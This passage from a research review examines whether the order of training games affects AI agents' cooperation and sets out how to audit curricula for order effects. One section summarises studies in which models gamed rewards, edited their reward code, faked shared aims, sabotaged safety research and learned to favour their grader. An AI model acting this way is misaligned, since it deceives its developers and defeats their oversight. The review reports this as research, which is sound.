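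| Game | Base | After imitation | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 60%, 57% | 43%, 34% | 42%, 31% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 54%, 54% | 16%, 13% | 12%, 9% |
| Group stag hunt | 87%, 87% | 81%, 75% | 85%, 76% |

The later training stages seem to have made models much less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the base models cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs, which may mean they hardly understood the game. Further training may have taught them to respond to incentives without making them less trusting. Results from the group stag hunt, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, support this reading. The trained models cooperated almost as often as the base models in that game when the payoff for cooperating was high.

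When the number of visible past rounds rose from two to forty, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. Incentives cannot fully explain this difference, because the averages cover six games whose payoffs were the same at each training stage. The later models seem to have become more sensitive to their partners' past behaviour, and most of the change had happened by the end of the imitation stage.

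The stages always came in the same order, and each added both a new kind of training and more training overall. The comparison therefore cannot show what would have happened if the models had learned from preferences before they learned from examples.

### From gaming tasks to wider misconduct

Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, gives further evidence that dispositions can spread between environments. Models rewarded in one set of environments later behaved differently in others. Most of this work concerns honesty and obedience, not cooperation between players.

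Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Denison and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks that the models could game, beginning with simple ones that rewarded flattery. Some models went on to edit the code that calculated their reward, which their training had not taught them to do. Some of these edits may not have been deliberate schemes, since a model might also change strange-looking code because it seemed broken.

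The experiment used a curriculum that progressed from mild to more serious gaming, but did not test the effect of that order. Each new stage also added another environment and more training. A later study, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that GPT-4o and several other models could game such tasks without training on the curriculum, by reflecting on earlier attempts within the prompt. A curriculum is therefore not necessary for gaming, though it may make gaming more common.

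Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) describes a larger effect in more realistic conditions. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, through further training on documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on real programming environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too. In tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases.

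When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable in that environment, the model cheated as much as before but became much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. So two models can learn the same behaviour in the same environment but develop different dispositions. Similarly, a model that learns to defect in a game its instructions describe as competitive might remain more trusting than one that learns to defect against partners it was supposed to help.

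*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, from another group, reports much less carry-over. Its models learned to cheat in particular situations and sometimes found new ways to cheat elsewhere, but did not become more generally misaligned. Unlike Anthropic's model, they were not trained on documents about cheating before reinforcement learning. Perhaps those documents changed what Anthropic's model learned from its later rewards, but the experiments also differed in other ways. To test whether the order matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on the documents before reinforcement learning and another copy on the same documents afterwards.

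### What more training does

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. It tests whether the model was learning to please its grader, the automatic system that scores its answers. A disposition to please the grader is hard to distinguish from a disposition to help, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

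The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke it when the grader favoured honesty |
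|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In separate programming tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later version had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

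The later version had the same training as the earlier one and then more of it, so the comparison varied the amount of training, not its order. The comparison still matters for anyone who trains models on games. A model rewarded for cooperating may learn to value cooperation or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Either model would cooperate in the next game if it expected the grader to reward cooperation, but only the first would reliably cooperate if it expected the grader to reward defection.

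### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained the weights of copies of a large language model on the same games in opposite orders and then compared the copies in a common test. Such an experiment may exist, since relevant work appears in several fields, but the studies above all varied something else. Madmoun and Lahlou compared different orders in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, but only the lessons in the agents' prompts changed, not the weights.

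Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, whose work Lu and colleagues built on, ran perhaps the closest experiment on weights. They trained a language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, first with selfish rewards and then with moral ones, some based on the model's actions and others on their consequences. The moral stage could undo the selfish strategy the model had learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games.

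In this case, later training overcame at least part of the effect of earlier training. But the game stayed the same and only the rewards changed, always from selfish to moral. A copy trained in the reverse order would make the comparison much more informative. If it ended up as selfish as a model trained only on selfish rewards, the later training would have erased the effect of the earlier moral training. If it remained more cooperative, even with new partners and in other games, the moral training would have left a lasting disposition.

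## Is it better to change the games gradually, abruptly or in a mixture?

A developer who has chosen a set of games still has to decide how to move between them. The games can change gradually, with each one much like the last, or abruptly, as when a stag hunt replaces a prisoner's dilemma. Training can also mix the games, switching back and forth between them throughout.

Experiments with people favour gradual change for a group that already cooperates and is moving towards a harder game. Abrupt change makes most sense for a group stuck in distrust, though this is based more on theory than on experiments. Mixing the games removes any fixed order, but it can teach an agent a single rule for games that call for different ones.

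### Growing a group one member at a time

The weak-link game gets harder as the group grows, because one player's low effort lowers everyone's payoff. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) collected earlier results from people who played it without talking. By the fifth round, both players were choosing 7, the highest effort, in 86% of 37 pairs. In all 14 groups of eight or more, someone was choosing 1, the lowest. Large organisations sometimes coordinate well, though, and Weber thought this might be because most of them started small.

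He tested the idea with groups of 12 students. In five groups, all 12 members played from the start, and the minimum effort fell to 1 in every group. Nine other groups each began with two players while the remaining ten students watched. After five or six rounds a third student joined, and the rest followed on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time. When these nine groups reached 12 players, three still had a minimum of 7, three had minimums of 3, 4 and 5, and three had fallen to 1.

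In three more groups, the newcomers waited in another room and never learned what the group had done before they joined. All three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

The payoffs help explain why growing the group worked only when newcomers knew its history. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. A player who chooses 7 earns 90 cents if all the others do too and loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1, while choosing 1 always earns 30 cents. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile for a player who is at least 50% sure that all the others will choose it. In a pair, this means being 50% sure of one person, but in a new group of 12 it means being about 94% sure of each of the 11 others, if their choices are independent. When one newcomer joins 11 people who reliably choose 7, the existing members need to be only 50% sure of the newcomer. But a newcomer who hasn't seen the history still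 faces 11 strangers, and the existing members know this, so they may doubt that the newcomer will choose 7.

Twelve people who play together give only one independent result, so there is less evidence than you would expect from the number of students. When Weber compared whole groups, chance alone would produce an advantage as large as the one he found for growing over starting large almost one time in ten. The experiment also had no pairs that jumped straight to 12 members with their history on display, so it is clearer evidence that a good start helps than that slow growth does. In Weber's follow-up study, four students acted as managers and decided when to add people. All four added them too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two then started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with minimum effort levels of 6 and 7.

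Gradual change can also teach people to expect a pattern of change. In one of Weber's groups, the minimum fell by 1 several times when someone joined. Members came to expect this and lowered their effort in advance. A training curriculum that always followed an easy game with a slightly less cooperative one might teach an agent a similar lesson.

People can also manage growth themselves. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave their weak-link groups or merge them, and made larger groups more profitable. Most communities ended up with large groups whose members chose high effort. The groups that others joined seem to have established a norm of maximum effort and a shared confidence that nobody would overreact to a temporary dip. People who doubted this at first were eventually persuaded.

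### Starting with small stakes

Partners can also build a relationship by raising the stakes. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had pairs of students play two prisoner's dilemmas in a row. In each game, a player could take *x* points or give the partner 3*x*. A computer chose the two values of *x* at random so that they added up to 10. The 110 students each played 20 of these two-game matches, each with a new partner.

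The joint payoff in the table is the average for both players over both games. It would be 20 if nobody ever cooperated and 60 if everyone always did.

| Stakes in first and second game | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in second game | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 2, 8 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 3, 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 4, 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 5, 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
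| 6, 4 | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 7, 3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 8, 2 | 16% | 27% | 27.4 |
| 9, 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |

Andreoni and Samuelson had predicted a peak like this one. In their theory, people differ in how confident they must be that a partner will cooperate before they cooperate themselves. When the second game has higher stakes, even fairly selfish players have reason to cooperate in the first, because doing so encourages the partner to cooperate later. But higher stakes in the second game also make a final betrayal more profitable. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that payoffs are highest when the second game's stakes are one and a half to two times the first's.

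Some rows contain the same two games in opposite orders, such as 4 then 6 and 6 then 4. Players earned more by starting small in three of these four comparisons. The exception was the most extreme split, 1 and 9.

Starting small helped because people cooperated much more in the small game when it came first, not because they trusted each other more when the stakes were high. In the game with stakes of 6, people cooperated 16% of the time when it came second and 24% when it came first. In the other three comparisons, people also cooperated less in the larger game when it came second. When both players cooperated in the first game, both cooperated again in only 26 of 232 matches.

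This doesn't mean that starting small damages trust, because the second game was also the last and players had no future games with their partner to protect. Andreoni and Samuelson cite an experiment by Binmore and colleagues in which people were more likely to trust a random partner with large amounts after risking small ones than when the large amounts came first. That is closer to what a designer would hope for from a gradual curriculum.

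People can learn to start small without help. In a later experiment, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) had both players propose a split before each match, and the computer used one of the proposals. Payoffs were again highest with stakes of 4 and then 6, and over time players moved towards small starts. They also earned more than players who had the same split imposed on them. Perhaps players learned something about their partner from a proposal to start small. If so, part of the benefit would be lost when a developer sets the schedule.

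### When the size of the step matters

Almost all of Weber's pairs had reached full effort before anyone joined them. Bednar and Page's argument against gradual change concerns a population that starts out cautious, where each step is so small that the closest precedent for the new game is the last one, which was played cautiously. Weber's results are consistent with this argument if gradual change preserves whatever behaviour came first, in which case it would help when players already trust each other and do harm when they don't.

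That is roughly right, with two qualifications. The first is that the old behaviour must still make sense in the new game. Choosing 7 is an equilibrium in a weak-link group of any size. But when Willis and colleagues studied apple-picking agents, restraint collapsed once the group reached five, even though they had added agents one at a time, because a selfish agent no longer benefited from holding back.

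The other qualification is that the result depends on how newcomers would play the new game. Suppose players repeat their previous action 80% of the time after a small change and 20% after a large one, and otherwise act like newcomers. Suppose also that cooperation spreads if more than half the group opens with it, and dies out if less than half does. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the factors combine. The last two columns give the share of the group that opens by cooperating.

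| Newcomers who would cooperate | Earlier behaviour | After a small change | After a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Trust | 94% | 76% |
| 70% | Distrust | 14% | 56% |
| 30% | Trust | 86% | 44% |
| 30% | Distrust | 6% | 24% |

The size of the change determines the outcome in only two of these cases. A large change lets a distrustful group escape its distrust if most newcomers would cooperate in the new game. If most newcomers would not, a trusting group needs small changes to stay trusting.

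Weber's experiment resembles the case of the trusting group facing a hard game, since groups that start with 12 members nearly always fail. Bednar and Page's model leaves this case out because its players start with the efficient action whenever they are not copying. A trusting population therefore never needs protection in a game where trust is efficient, and the model's results can support abrupt change without contradicting Weber's.

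Duffy and Fehr's groups most closely resemble the distrustful group facing an easier game. Six of the seven groups that moved suddenly from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt began cooperating. This gives some support to abrupt change, but no group made the same move in small steps, so the suddenness may not have caused the cooperation.

Brandts and Cooper's experiment is harder to fit in. Their employees had a history of low effort, and a higher bonus helped many groups escape it. But large increases had no more impact than small ones, although a larger increase should have made high effort attractive to more people. Even the small increases were sudden and visible to everyone, so perhaps the employees treated any change as a signal to try again. If so, the increases worked because everyone noticed them at the same moment. A bonus that rose by a fraction of a point per round might not have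 worked, but the experiment did not include one.

The last row of the table is the hardest case. A distrustful group is playing a game in which newcomers also distrust each other, and neither a small change nor a large one helps. A designer could instead jump to a game where cooperation is easy, then return to the hard one in small steps. The hunting agents that first trained with worthless plants had such an easy game, and they kept hunting together even though their rewards then returned to normal in a single step. People may need a more gradual return. Brandts and Cooper's groups kept up their effort better when the bonus fell only part of the way back, but those groups also had better incentives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the size of the cut.

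### Mixing the games

If games alternate throughout training, no game has a long run at the start or end. The simple learner described earlier estimates how likely its partners are to cooperate, and moves that estimate 2% of the way towards 100% after each cooperation and towards 0% after each defection. Its estimate ended at 12% after 100 rounds with cooperators followed by 100 with defectors, and at 88% in the reverse order. If the partners switch every ten rounds instead, the two orders end at about 45% and 55%, and if they switch every round, both end at about 50%.

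The order effect is almost gone, but the learner now expects the same behavior from every partner. In a stag hunt where cooperating requires two-thirds confidence that the partner will cooperate, it will play safe even with partners who always do. A learner that could tell the two kinds of partner apart would keep a separate estimate for each and finish at about 93% for one and 7% for the other. It would reach the same estimates if it met all of one kind first, so telling partners apart solves both the order problem and the pooling problem.

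People had similar trouble in Cooper and Van Huyck's number-choosing games, where players whose game changed at random adjusted too little to each version. Yet in the same set of experiments, people who played 75 varied stag hunts seem to have learned a principle they could use elsewhere. Mutual cooperation was the best answer in every stag hunt, while the number-choosing games required players to expect different things at different ranks. Training on a mixture of games that all reward cooperation may therefore give an agent a general disposition to trust, and mixing games that reward trust with games that reward exploitation may give it a vague average of the two.

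Language models can also settle on one rule for a mixed set of problems. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, models came to follow almost every wrong hint even when only half the hints in training were right. Always following the hint would then have earned half as much reward as working out every answer. But the models had only half a billion parameters, and copying a hint earned at least twice as much as guessing among four options. A more capable model might have learned to check the hints.

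### Varied training and reward-seeking

A mixture might also teach an agent to work out what each environment rewards and then do that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. A model can do this without reward hacking. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly.

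Meinke also co-wrote Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

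One reason to expect this is the amount of practice each rule gets. An agent that spends 1,000 rounds on one game can practise a rule that suits only that game 1,000 times. If it spreads those rounds evenly over 100 games, it can practise each specialised rule only ten times, but it can still practise a rule that works in all of them 1,000 times.

The post works through this idea in a toy model. Each of an AI model's responses either involves reasoning about reward or does not. Whichever kind earns more reward becomes more common, and the skill behind it improves with use. What the AI learns in one environment also carries over to others, especially similar ones.

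In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage that specialised skills are too slow to overcome, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments acts like speeding up the learning of whatever transfers best between them. When reward-seeking has an initial advantage, it can win even if it is much rarer at first, provided training is varied enough. The toy model assumes that improving at a task through reward-seeking doesn't improve the specialised skills, or vice versa, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic.

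The starting point matters here, as it does for groups of people. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how the tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning affect what it learns, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics that favour the tendencies that are already strongest. If these dynamics are strong, a mixture of games would not give trust and distrust an equal chance, and a model already inclined to defect might learn to defect more.

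A reward-seeking agent trained on a mixture of stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas could look well adapted, cooperating in the stag hunts and defecting in the dilemmas, whichever came first. But its cooperation would depend on what it believed the grader would reward, so it might not last where the agent expected betrayal to score well. A developer worried only about order effects might miss this problem.

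How often this happens in practice is uncertain. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate that experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many ways, so these results do not show whether the variety of their training caused the difference.

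Variety is also separate from mixing, since a hundred games played one after another are just as varied as the same hundred shuffled together. *Physics of RL* assumes that training covers all the environments at once. It mentions that a curriculum of increasing difficulty seems to lead to similar conclusions, but does not present those results. SPIRAL's comparison of three shuffled games with one game alone cannot separate the benefit of adding games from the effect of shuffling them. Separating the two would require a model trained on the same three games in turn.

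## How can a training curriculum be audited for order effects?

A developer who has trained an agent on stag hunts, then prisoner's dilemmas, then public goods games might want to know whether another order would have made it more trusting. The developer can record the original training in detail, train copies of the agent in other orders, and give every copy the same tests after each stage. The developer can then train all the copies on the same further material to see whether their differences fade. Researchers have used each of these steps, mostly to study skill and forgetting, but combining them to study strategic dispositions is still a proposal.

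### Recording the sequence and changing it

The developer should save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each training stage and log the stage's payoffs, instructions, number of rounds, partners, random seeds and learning settings. A list of games is not enough, because what an agent learns from a game also depends on its partners, how much it is still exploring, and how fast its weights are changing at that point.

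Nobody seems to have published a log this complete for games, but simpler records have proved useful. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every batch of answers a small language model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. They then trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate those answers, with one pass through the batches in original, reversed or shuffled order.

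The copy trained in the original order closely matched the trained model. The reversed copy's score on one maths test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it trained on answers from earlier and earlier in the original training. The shuffled copy finished between the other two. All three trained on the same material, so this is an order effect, though on skill rather than disposition. The most recent material had the most influence, as expected of a copy that only imitates what it is trained on.

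To audit a curriculum of games, the developer would train copies of the agent from the checkpoint before the first game. Some copies should repeat the original order, to show how much the results differ by chance, and others should play the games in reverse. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) carefully controlled its test of task order, keeping the tasks, the schedule of return visits and all the training settings the same.

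Three games have only six possible orders, so a developer can test them all. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) reports results for all six orders of three simulated robots, and performance depended strongly on the order when the tasks shared the same output layer. Five games have 120 orders, so the developer has to choose which to test. Reversing the sequence is a sensible start because it changes both the first game and the last. If that makes a difference, the developer can train further copies of the agent with only one end of the sequence changed to see which end matters.

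A learning rate that falls during training complicates the comparison because it gives earlier games more influence. Keeping the original schedule shows the developer what another order would have produced in practice. Training an extra set of copies at a constant learning rate would show how much of the effect comes from the schedule.

### Testing after every stage

Testing an agent only before and after its whole curriculum can miss large changes in between. *Coopshift* tested one family of models, Nemotron-Cascade, on the same six social dilemmas after each of seven successive training stages. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see up to forty past rounds, and how many points lower that rate was than when they could see only two.

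| Latest training | Cooperation | Fall with longer history |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (base model) | 54.5% | 6.4 |
| Imitating examples | 45.8% | 10.6 |
| Human preferences | 38.7% | 19.9 |
| Following instructions | 55.9% | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| Programming | 55.5% | 7.5 |
| Software repair | 54.3% | 10.4 |

Cooperation fell by 16 points during training and then recovered in a single stage, so the first and last models cooperated equally often. Testing only those two models would have suggested that training changed nothing. The last model also seems to react more strongly to a long history than the base model did. Training used only one order of stages, so these results can't show whether order mattered, but they suggest where a developer might look, for example by swapping the preference and instruction stages.

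It is hard to guess how later training stages will change an earlier habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that the model Tülu 3 had learned by imitating examples. Later training strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but the quirks generally did not disappear.

### The probe battery

A probe battery is a fixed set of test games that the agent never trains on. Each game needs a fresh conversation, an empty memory and frozen weights, since earlier test games can otherwise influence later ones. Published studies have used most of the items below, but no standard battery exists for order effects.

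| Probe | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| One-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperating for its own sake from cooperating to gain later |
| A repeated game with an announced last round | The same, with a partner the agent already knows |
| A stag hunt in which newcomers are divided | Differences in expectations from equal expectations |
| New partners that follow fixed scripts | General trust from trust in a familiar partner |
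| Renamed and reordered actions | A response to words or positions from a response to payoffs |
| Changed payoffs | A fixed rule from a weighing of incentives |
| Questions about what the partner will do | Beliefs from preferences |
| Questions about the payoffs | Unwillingness to cooperate from failure to understand |

The items are most informative in combination. If the copies trained on the stag hunt first cooperate more in a new stag hunt and expect more cooperation from strangers, but play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma just like the other copies, the order probably changed their beliefs. If they cooperate more in both games but don't expect more cooperation from others, a changed preference or habit is more likely. If the difference disappears when the actions are renamed, they may only have learned to favour a word.

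A model's stated expectation may not drive its choice, so the tester should check by supplying the expectation. In the stag hunt with a two-thirds threshold, the tester could tell every copy that its partner has a 60% chance of cooperating in one game and a 70% chance in another. Copies that differed only in their beliefs about strangers should then make the same choices.

Auditing with only one-shot games can be misleading. *Coopshift* included a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone but every volunteer gives up some of their own payoff. In one-shot games, models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often after training on preferences or rewards than they had after the imitation stage. In repeated play, they volunteered about 7 percentage points less often after the later training. The difference between stages shifted toward less volunteering under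 repeated play in all seven model families.

The announced last round is useful because the agent has no future cooperation to protect. In a public goods game, *Coopshift* found that models contributed less when they could see the record of past rounds, even when the prompt said the current round was the last. The difference averaged 16 points after the imitation stage and 12 after preference or reward training, though it varied widely between models. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing in that round whatever the record showed, so these models were not simply calculating their future earnings.

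The questions about payoffs help auditors avoid mistaking incompetence for a disposition. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested whether teams did better when they knew who had written a note. One model showed no difference before training, but only because its teams could not complete the task in either condition.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Testing agents on a broad set of games is practical. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports almost 52,000 trials with 25 models from seven developers, using 38 games that covered cooperation, coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining and competition. Sixteen of the models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The other nine, which were more expensive to run, played only the scripted opponents. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including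 tit-for-tat, Grim and always defecting.

The models behaved similarly in coordination and competition games but not in cooperation games, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed sharply between generations. In OpenAI's Mini line, they fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash line, they rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. The survey's headline figure, a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, is the drop from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano; the fall within the Mini line was eightfold.

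This shows that a developer cannot assume an audit of one version will hold for the next, though it does not isolate the effect of training order.

The survey also shows why an audit should measure more than average cooperation. In the first nine rounds of ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 73% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 62%. In the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have shown a gap of about 11 percentage points, but not the 57-point gap in the last round.

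The figures for the nine expensive models are less precise because each played only one trial per game and opponent. Comparing them with the other sixteen is also difficult, since how cooperative a model looks depends on its opponents if it returns cooperation. An audit avoids this problem by giving every copy the same opponents.

### Further training for every copy

Copies trained in opposite orders finish on different games, so they all need training on the same material before the final test to make their most recent experience the same. Any difference that remains after this shared training is more likely to be a lasting disposition.

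de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, show how much this step can reveal. They took two versions of the model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful, self-interested behaviour. One had learned from example answers alone, while the other had first trained on documents about the principles behind them. Both then trained on the same ordinary instructions, which had nothing to do with that behaviour. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. With only one training run for each version, the exact figures are uncertain.

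Those two versions had learned from different material, but de la Fuente and Conmy also tested the effect of timing. The model kept the new behaviour when they mixed ordinary answers into the behavioural training from the start, but the behaviour eroded when they added the ordinary answers only afterwards. This is direct evidence that the schedule of training can affect a language model's conduct as well as its skill, although the experiment didn't compare opposite orders or involve games.

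*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a model that helps estimate how long the shared training should last. Its agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and it counts how often its environment has rewarded each. Suppose it has seen the rule rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times. Ignoring its initial beliefs, it needs 80 further rewards for the task alone before the counts are equal. If the counts were 900 and 100, it would need 800. An agent that remembered only its last 100 experiences would need about 45 in either case.

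If agents learn cumulatively, a difference that survives a short period of shared training may still be temporary, so the developer should test several times during this period to see whether the gap is shrinking. The tests should record how often each copy defects, not just what it usually does, because an agent in Brennan and colleagues' model starts breaking the rule more often well before rule-breaking becomes its most common choice.

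Further training on ordinary text with no games in it would show whether a disposition fades as the agent learns other things. Further training on cooperative games would show whether experience can correct the disposition, which is a harder test for a distrustful agent that never tries cooperating. Both tests seem worth running, though no study has done so for order effects.

### Counting runs, not games

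Suppose that copies trained in one order cooperate 50% of the time and copies trained in the other order 40%. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If every test game were independent, the number of games needed for each order would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The independent unit for comparing training orders is the training run, not the game, because chance events in training also make copies differ. Playing 385 games with one copy from each order would measure those two copies very precisely but reveal little about the orders.

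Suppose the true cooperation rates of copies trained in the same order vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two such copies will differ by at least 10 points almost half the time. If the developer tests one copy from each order and treats the 385 games as independent, the result will look statistically significant about 63% of the time even when order has no effect.

With *σ* as the standard deviation between runs and *d* as the difference to detect, the number of runs needed for each order is about

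2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

If the difference the developer wants to detect between orders and the spread between copies trained in the same order are both 10 points, the developer needs 16 runs per order, assuming enough test games to measure each copy almost perfectly. With 100 games per copy, the developer would need about 20 runs, and with 400 games about 17. The number of runs rises with the square of the spread between copies.

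| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per order to detect 10 points |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 16 |
| 20 points | 63 |
| 40 points | 251 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) found a spread as large as the one in the last row. Across ten runs, agents that learned the sections of one level in reverse order won 48.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 39.7 percentage points. Agents that learned the sections in the usual order won about 46 percentage points more often, a difference large enough to detect with ten runs.

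An audit should report every run as well as the mean, because the mean can hide large differences between runs. Four of the ten reversed runs behind that average won less than 10% of the time, so the other six must have averaged at least 74%. Something similar could happen in a stag hunt, with most copies learning to cooperate and a few never learning to.

Current experiments on language models are often much smaller. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* used three runs for each combination of model and training method. With three runs per order and a spread of 10 points, an audit could reliably detect only differences of 23 points or more, so a null result would be weak evidence that order is harmless. Even with 16 runs per order, observing no difference would rule out only effects larger than about 7 points.

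Testing many measures raises the risk of false alarms. Ten measures applied after each of five stages give 50 comparisons, and two or three would probably look significant by chance. The developer should choose one main measure before training begins, such as first-move cooperation with strangers at the end of the shared training, and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Cheaper versions and what they miss

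The tests cost little. The survey of 25 models cost $1,950, or less than 4 cents per trial. At that price, testing each of 32 copies on 500 games at four points in training would cost about $2,400. Training the copies is the expensive part, and may be unaffordable for a large model.

Using small models makes many runs practical, but they may behave quite differently from large ones. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. When asked for an immediate answer, the smallest, Llama-3-8B, cooperated about 2% of the time, while the three larger ones, including Llama-3-70B from the same family, always cooperated. An order effect in a small model would therefore be a reason to test the large one, but it wouldn't be enough to predict the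 result.

Another option is to branch late, keeping most of the original training and changing only the order of the last few stages. This takes much less compute, and it tests the actual model. But all the copies share the same early training, so this method cannot detect an effect of the first game. If early experience has already fixed the agent's disposition, the late branches will look alike and auditors will wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter.

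Replaying saved data, as Sheng and colleagues did, removes the need to generate new answers. In one test, the answers from only the last of 1,000 steps were enough to recover nearly all of the final performance. For games, however, replay leaves out part of what the audit is meant to measure. An agent that learned caution first would have played the next game differently, and its partners would have responded differently, but a saved transcript contains only the original agent's choices. Imitation also favours whatever comes last, so replay could exaggerate the influence of the final game.

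A reasonable compromise would be to try many orders on small models, branch from late checkpoints of the large one, and save full reruns for orders that seem to matter in both. No published study has tested how well this would work.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests might miss an internal difference between two copies that does not yet affect their choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the internal source of cooperation in Llama-3-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. After each layer, they estimated which action the model would choose if it stopped there. For about three quarters of the layers, it leaned towards defecting. The estimated chance of cooperating then rose sharply to 95%, before the final layer reduced it to 39%.

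A single direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, also controlled the choice. Fixing the strength of this pattern at one layer could move the chance of cooperating from 0% to about 93% while the model still wrote fluently. The base model already showed the surge towards cooperation, and more strongly, so later training had restrained the tendency rather than created it.

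An auditor could measure the same pattern in copies trained in different orders. This is only a proposal, and there are reasons for caution. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their search with new prompts, they found a different direction, and holding its strength fixed had little effect on the choice. The surge also appeared only when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the measurement may reflect a reaction to those words more than a general disposition.

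Internal readings also do not reliably predict behaviour. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results, Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading of three models, at 82%, yet it almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. This contradicts their claim that the final reading matches how cooperatively the models play when they reason this way. For now, internal measurements can supplement a probe battery but not replace it.

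### Wording and models that recognise tests

Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than the payoffs do. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the two actions "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models, which had always cooperated, did so between 36% and 52% of the time. Rescaling the payoffs made little difference. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, the same models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

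Language models can cooperate without the word. In the survey of 25 models, which named the actions with pairs of letters, the most cooperative models still cooperated about 70% of the time. But if a battery uses only one set of names, an auditor could mistake an effect on how the model responds to those names for an effect on trust. The auditor should randomize the names and their order, and give every copy the same set of variations.

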